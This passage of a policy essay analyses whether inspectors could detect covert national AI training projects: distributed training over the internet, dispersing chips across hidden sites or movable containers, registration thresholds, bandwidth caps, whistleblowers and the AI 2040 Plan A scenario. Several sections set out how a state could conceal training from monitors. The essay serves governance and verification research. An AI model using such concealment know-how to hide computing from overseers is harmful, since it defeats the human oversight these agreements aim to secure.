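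The hourly figure assumes that a site keeps training while it sends and receives. If it had to pause training and had only three minutes an hour for the exchange, it would need a link of about 89 gigabits per second. In *Import AI 398*, Clark describes a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, that avoids the pause by sending the model in pieces during training and also rounds the updates to fewer digits. Together with the less frequent exchanges, these changes cut traffic about a hundredfold compared with standard training.

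Sites can also leave out most of each update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest 1 in 64 changes and saved the rest for later rounds. At their settings, a site training the trillion-parameter model would upload about 61 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home connection. However, each of their sites downloaded every other site's update separately, so with 100 sites, each site would download about 6 gigabits per second, more than in the uncompressed example with a central server.

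### The largest runs so far

The best-documented training runs over the internet are small by the standards of leading AI companies. The last column gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations in each run, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model learns from).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
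| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups, most with 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B scored about as well on several standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record and says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. 0G Labs was promoting its own product, and it promised in the same announcement to retrain the model publicly and release it. Until outsiders can examine that model, Covenant-72B is the better evidence.

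Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4, the largest single run it knew of in 2025. Covenant-72B, an internet run that finished later, also used about a thousandth as much as Grok 4, and the largest companies have probably moved further ahead since. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips for that this decade.

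This gap is weak evidence of what a government could do. Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is probably feasible at the largest scale, and that the main obstacle is getting enough people to contribute chips. A state that already owned 100,000 chips would not have that problem.

Training spread over many sites would still lose some efficiency, because chips sit idle while the sites exchange updates and the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Lidin and colleagues report that their chips computed for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds, so they worked about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. They describe their connections as ordinary, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. But at their settings each update was about 16 gigabits, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed. That is about twice the entire reported pause,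 so the real connections may have been faster.

The loss in learning could be larger. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training on eight sites instead of one was equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing power. Extending the trend, Epoch AI estimates a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. At 100 sites, the same trend gives a loss of about 2.5-fold, so 100,000 chips spread across them would do the work of about 40,000 at one site. For the 20 clusters that Scher and Thiergart imagined, it gives a 1.8-fold loss, well above the 30% overhead they allowed for.

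Newer results are more favourable to distributed training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of standard training using eight separate groups of chips, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with the standard method. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports using Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about the speed the trillion-parameter example needs. Nobody has published a comparable test with 100 sites or a trillion parameters.

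In the Google method, the groups do not wait for each other. If one drops out, the rest keep training, and when it returns, it copies the current model from another group. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. The researchers wanted to handle hardware failures, but the method could also keep a training run going after an inspector closed one of its sites.

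### One hundred sites to keep secret

Clark points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers, and that distributed training undermines this assumption. If a project split 100,000 H100-equivalents evenly over 100 sites, each site would draw 1 to 2 megawatts, low enough for its power use to pass for that of a hospital or hotel.

However, the state now has 100 sites to keep secret. Suppose each has an independent 3% chance of exposure in a year (an invented figure). The chance that all 100 escape is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one is found is about 95%. The result depends heavily on the 3%:

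| Yearly chance of exposure per site | At least one found in a year | At least one found in five years | Sites still hidden after five years, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99.5 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 95 |
| 3% | 95% | More than 99.9% | 86 |

Dispersal protects most of the computing power but makes the whole project harder to keep secret. If inspectors had an even chance of finding one 100,000-chip site within a year, splitting it into 100 small sites would reduce the chance of any discovery only if each had less than a 0.7% chance of being found, about one-seventieth of the large site's.

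The chances of exposure may not be independent, because the sites belong to one project and may share a feature that inspectors know how to recognise. Suppose they are equally likely to share one or not, and each site has a 6% yearly chance of exposure if they do and none if they don't. The average is still 3%, but the chance of finding at least one site in a year falls from 95% to 50%. Inspectors would find about six sites in that year if the sites shared such a feature, and none otherwise, however many sites there were.

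As with duplicate weapons plants, a single purchasing record or informant could expose dozens of sites. But staff at one site may not know where the others are. The authorities might also mistake a building with 1,000 chips for the premises of a small company that had failed to register, and punish the company without looking further.

Inspectors who found one site could check its computers for signs of a larger project. With DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, which may be far too large for 1,000 chips to have trained alone. Records of incoming updates would be stronger evidence. Other methods leave less evidence. *Agora* (2026), the paper on Pluralis-8B, for example, describes a system that splits the model among the participants, so none of them ever has all of it.

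### Data centers in containers

Manufacturers already sell data centers in containers, which might be used to move computing power out of an inspector's reach. Koopmanschap and Barten give the example of the American company Vertiv's SmartMod, which has two to six cooling units inside and condensers outside. Vertiv and the French company Schneider Electric also offer prefabricated designs of about 1 megawatt, but these come with separate chillers and are much less portable.

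If each 12-metre container held about 100 H100-equivalents, the project in the example would fill 1,000 containers. Newer chips fit more computing into the same space, but a single rack of them can use more than the container's 100 kilowatts, so power and cooling limit how much computing a container can hold before floor space does.

Memory is another constraint. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. A container of one hundred H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, has 8 terabytes of GPU memory. Training a model that large would require the operator to keep some of the data in slower memory, join containers with fast links (which makes them harder to move), or split the model among containers (which changes and may increase the traffic between them).

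A lorry can carry a container anywhere, but the container can compute only where it has as much electricity as a mid-size business needs and, in the hourly example, a data connection of several gigabits per second. A state that wanted to move containers at short notice would have to prepare power and data connections in advance at more sites than it had containers. Inspectors could then look for unused connections, much as investigators in Iraq checked the warehouses where mobile laboratories had supposedly parked.

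Generators would remove the need for a grid connection but would require fuel deliveries. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so one container would need about 600 litres a day. A few containers could run this way without attracting much notice, but the whole project of 1,000 would need about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 large tankers, and a supply operation to deliver it.

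Moving containers would not necessarily interrupt the project, because the Google method lets a group leave and rejoin. If each container spent one week in every 13 being moved and reconnected (an invented schedule), the project would lose about 8% of its computing time. That loss is small, but it assumes that connections are ready at the new site, so containers are fully relocatable only where a state has already built sites for them.

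### Lower thresholds and their costs

One response is to require registration of much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several proposed agreements. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at roughly 100 H100-equivalents, and Anthony Aguirre would require one starting at roughly 1,000.

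The draft treaty would also ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed would need more than six years to reach that limit. But 100 such groups working together could reach it in about 24 days, or in about two months if they were 2.5 times less efficient. A limit on each site is therefore not enough, and inspectors would also have to determine which sites were working together.

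A lower threshold helps because every unregistered site above it becomes a violation, so inspectors do not have to prove what the chips were doing. It does not make hidden sites easier to detect, and it burdens many more honest owners. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, which a university department or a small company might own. At the IAEA's rate of about 3,000 field checks a year, visiting each of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts once would take between three and ten years. Most of them probably have few AI chips, but inspectors would need some way to know which.

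The draft treaty would also cover volunteer projects. It starts monitoring training runs at 10^22 operations, and all three runs in the table exceeded that. Pluralis-8B also relied mostly on consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Extending a register to these cards would bring in people who bought a computer to play games.

Baker and colleagues choose a higher threshold for this reason. They cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so as not to intrude on smaller users. They also want to verify that nobody has a large, decentralised collection of chips. These aims are compatible only if the threshold applies to all the chips in a project, wherever they are, so inspectors would again have to find the connections between sites.

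### Limiting and watching the links

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict how fast AI chips can exchange data. A limit built into the hardware could let chips communicate freely within a small group but only slowly with anything outside it. Training across many sites would then take longer or produce a worse model.

A suitable speed cap is hard to choose. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would stop the uncompressed hourly exchange in the example, which needs 4.4 gigabits per second, but not the compressed uploads, which need only 61 megabits per second. A central server could keep the downloads small too. A cap of 60 megabits per second would interfere with both exchanges, but an honest user would then need about 15 days to download a 10-terabyte dataset. It would also hamper companies that use AI chips to process video, although it might barely affect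 a chatbot that sends only text. The operators of a hidden project could respond by exchanging updates less often, with some loss of quality.

Network monitoring would look for suspicious traffic without limiting connection speeds. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from it, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. That is true of a single site, but a project spread over many sites has to send its updates over outside links. In the uncompressed example, each site would send 48 terabytes a day and receive the same amount, and a central server for 100 sites would handle 440 gigabits per second in each direction. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic but not its volume.

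Compression weakens this signature as well. At 61 megabits per second, a site would upload less than a terabyte a day, which could easily be backups or video, so analysts would have to find a pattern across many sites. Covenant-72B had one because its participants all uploaded their updates after each 20-minute round, whereas the Google method sends small pieces continuously. To find such patterns among unregistered sites, network operators would have to record which customers exchange data with each other, including the great majority who have nothing to do with AI.

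At registered sites, inspectors could monitor data traffic more selectively. Baker and colleagues propose devices that copy the data passing between AI chips and check whether it fits the declared work. This might expose a declared data center that was secretly contributing to a larger run. Both sides would have to trust the devices, which would handle valuable models and private data, and Baker and colleagues say the technology still needs substantial development. The devices also would not help at sites where they had not been installed.

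## Proposals for finding a covert national AI project

If a state is hiding a project, its customs service, utilities and police can help keep inspectors away from the site. Inspectors then depend heavily on people who know about the project, other governments' intelligence, and the right to visit undeclared sites.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, which could run in a hidden data center or in a known one whose operators do not report everything. They propose six layers of verification and argue that each could establish compliance on its own if governments built it fully.

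| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices check the data passing between chips against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Inspectors compare declared work with measurements such as power use | The analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
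| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues expect three layers of verification (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) to help with every part of the task, including finding hidden data centers, but they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. These layers need relatively little preparation, while a state could probably evade the technical layers until research on them advances substantially. The paper's list of open research problems covers only the technical layers, partly because the work is unclassified. The public therefore knows least about the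 methods most important for finding an undeclared site.

They describe the six layers as largely independent, which is doubtful for the three that rely on people. A small, loyal staff would produce few whistleblowers, reveal little in interviews and offer intelligence agencies few recruits. With a 50% chance each of exposing a project, these three layers would together have an 88% chance if they were independent, but only a 50% chance if they always succeeded or failed together.

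### How many people would have to keep quiet

The risk of exposure depends heavily on the size of the staff. The table below uses invented rates for the chance that any one person who knows about the project exposes it in a given year.

| People who know | 0.1% each: within 1 year | 0.1% each: within 5 years | 0.01% each: within 1 year | 0.01% each: within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 1% | 5% |
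| 500 | 39% | 92% | 5% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 86% | More than 99.9% | 18% | 63% |

Even the lower rate may be too high. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had up to 65,000 workers, about 16 years after the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat. If the workforce had been that large throughout, this would be one defection in about a million person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of losing someone in ten years. But many Soviet workers probably knew too little to expose anything, and they could not easily leave the country or contact a foreign government.

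A whistleblower programme would try to encourage more insiders to report by offering a safe channel and a reward. Baker and colleagues want such programmes to be narrow in scope and to keep reports out of public view, and they consider ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state. Inspectors could offer asylum to an engineer who left the country, but could do much less for relatives who stayed behind.

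Inspectors can interview people who have not come forward on their own, ask several of them about the same building, and compare the answers, although in Iraq inspectors learned most from interviews when they also had documents. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

Inspectors could also track AI specialists, since those who join a covert project might stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that they were working on a bomb. But if a country has 20,000 AI specialists and 5% of them change careers or stop publishing each year, 1,000 people drop out of view for ordinary reasons. A project that recruited 200 people would be hard to pick out unless they were unusually prominent or came from the same few teams.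 An agreement that restricted AI research would make this even harder, because it would push many more people out of the field.

### From a tip to a visit

A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. A challenge inspection suits a data center better than a lorry-mounted weapons unit because much of a data center is fixed. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tonnes. A well-prepared host might remove many of these servers within 12 hours, the minimum notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could not remove a 10-megawatt power supply and the matching cooling plant in that time, and inspectors could ask what the equipment was for.

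The host could instead refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that other parties could presume the host was hiding a more serious one. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside, but the rule would not oblige anyone to act. In 1993, for example, North Korea refused a special inspection and kept the sites closed.

Shared intelligence may not convince third countries. Two rival powers may each trust their own agencies, but a third country asked to support sanctions has to take the accuser's word unless the accuser risks exposing its source. That country may well hesitate, since the claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories proved false.

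### A covert project in numbers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues, attempts to estimate how large a covert national project could be. The nonprofit is best known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI. It now proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario presents its recommendation, called Plan A, as a story, and a set of supplements explains the assumptions.

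In the story, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the story but is not a listed author, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the agreement has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. He reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from the size of the data centers and manufacturers' customer records. He then assumes the worst, that China has hidden all of the remaining 1.5% and is using it for military AI.

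The authors' own figures for a covert project are mostly lower. They consider a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, with both sides working competently. They estimate, with an 80% range, that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The table converts the various figures using the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

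| | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate of chips diverted, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Everything untraced, in Alexander's account | 3 million | 1.5% |

The word "unambiguous" makes the range wider than it would be for projects that nobody suspected. The United States might have strong suspicions about some of these chips. But Western governments strongly suspected that the Soviets had biological weapons for years before they confronted Moscow, so a government that hides a project well enough to leave doubt may gain a good deal of time.

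The project in the scenario would draw 500 megawatts to 1 gigawatt at the earlier estimate of 1 to 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or less with newer chips. It sits under a hydroelectric dam, which provides plenty of cold water and electricity that need not cross the public grid. Satellite images might still show the excavation and deliveries.

### How long it would have to stay hidden

The authors expect a covert project to progress slowly because it has little computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which gives the monitored projects about 200 times as much computing power as the covert one. Alexander reports a calculation that even a project using the whole 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

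How long a covert project would take to make up a 200-fold difference depends on how quickly training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cited, the covert project would need less than five years to be able to do what the monitored projects could do at the start. It would need almost eight years with a twofold yearly improvement and about 13 with a 1.5-fold improvement. The monitored projects would have advanced by then, but a project can be dangerous without being the most advanced.

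Plan A therefore tries to slow improvements in training methods and to let AI advance mainly through more computing, which a hidden project cannot copy. The plan also makes all AI research public, which makes this harder because a covert project would get any new method as soon as anyone else did. Plan A would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as large collections of training tasks or methods that work only on a very large scale.

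In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover a method so efficient that it needs only modest hardware. Limiting large data centers would then not be enough, so the reader wanted legal restrictions on spreading the research itself. Another participant replied that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the method, and either could run it in secret. A third doubted that small laboratories would make such a discovery, because most progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing. If that is wrong, Plan A greatly overestimates how long a covert project needs.

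The longer the project takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it. These figures assume the same chance of detection every year:

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

A passage that a reader quotes on AI Futures Project's blog gives its authors' estimate that the covert project in their story has a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. If the project were certain to progress fast enough but needed ten years, inspectors would need about a 21% chance of finding it each year to reduce its chance of success to 10%. A lower annual chance would be enough if the project might also fail by progressing too slowly.

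The authors say they would be very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed, because they expect governments to have better lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing private data by then. Inspectors cannot use either technology yet. Without them, the authors still think governments would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure.

Many members of the team also had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They list the subject among those where further research could considerably improve the analysis. In the story, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over the work of programmers. They expect more confidently that covert projects would be much more worrying if it began later, because a hidden cluster could then start with AI that already speeds up research.

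### A comparison with smuggling

Existing smuggling gives a rough check on the estimate that a state could hide at most about 1.4% of the world's computing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total at that time. The low end of its range, 290,000, is 1.4%.

The two figures measure different things. Many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centers that inspectors could find once China agreed to inspections. *AI 2040* also assumes that the United States enforces its rules competently, which it has not done so far with export controls. The chips smuggled by 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of the 200 million in the scenario. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.4% is not a safe upper limit for a government that starts early and faces weak enforcement.

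There are signs that China's government is already involved in smuggling chips. Buckley and Barnes, in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, has for at least two years been running a campaign to acquire advanced chips. Their sources, current and former officials from other governments who spoke anonymously, say the campaign includes helping Chinese companies smuggle chips, and that its working team reports directly to the minister. Two years is longer than the head start in the scenario. But the reported aim is to overcome export controls, and nothing in the report suggests that the ministry is building a secret cluster in case of a future treaty.

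In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in data centers that governments could declare. Alexander's account gives a similar figure, 98.5%, but both come from the same group, so their agreement provides little additional evidence.

### Whether cheating would pay

One paper argues that a covert project with less than a 10% chance of winning would not be worth attempting. A reader who quoted the figure objected that China might sign the agreement to slow American AI, which would benefit China even if its secret project failed.

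That objection is valid but incomplete, because China could slow America just as much by signing the agreement and complying, without risking discovery. A more likely reason to cheat is insurance. Each government might keep some chips back because it suspects the other of doing so or expects the agreement to collapse. Alexander himself considers collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and cites the nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent.

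The value of a hidden stock of chips also depends on how much computing everyone else has. A state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would gain little advantage if monitored data centers held 200 million, but the same 100,000 might be the largest cluster anywhere if an agreement had shut down most of the world's AI computing. Stricter agreements therefore need better detection. Plan A avoids some of this problem by letting the monitored stock grow, but a government that withdrew from the agreement could then use a very large stock for forbidden research.

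### Three inspections or seven

A dispute over nuclear testing shows why a state might resist inspections. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer data did not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

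The difference between three and seven visits mattered less than how well instruments could narrow the search. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random visits would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Negotiators who could not agree to more visits could still have improved the odds by investing in seismology.

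More AI inspections would give other states more assurance but expose more secrets. Inspectors cannot take away the missiles they see, but someone with enough access to a data center might be able to copy a valuable model. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer methods that confirm compliance without revealing models, data or code, but warn that verification could still leak sensitive information and concentrate power. A reader on AI Futures Project's blog found the prospect of two governments monitoring all computing in real time at least as frightening as superintelligence.

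Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would leave fewer secrets for inspectors to steal, but it would also give that research to the covert project. Keeping research secret would have the opposite effects, so negotiators would have to choose between making inspection easier to accept and making cheating harder.

Panda's emphasis on politics fits large projects, and Koopmanschap and Barten's emphasis on the difficulty of finding hidden facilities fits small ones. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts would probably attract suspicion, and the outcome would then depend on whether the host country let inspectors in and what other governments did if it refused. A few thousand chips in an ordinary building might never attract suspicion, and political will wouldn't help inspectors find them. If training methods keep improving, the dangerous projects will shift from large sites towards small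 ones.

No government has yet had to carry out these proposals. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.
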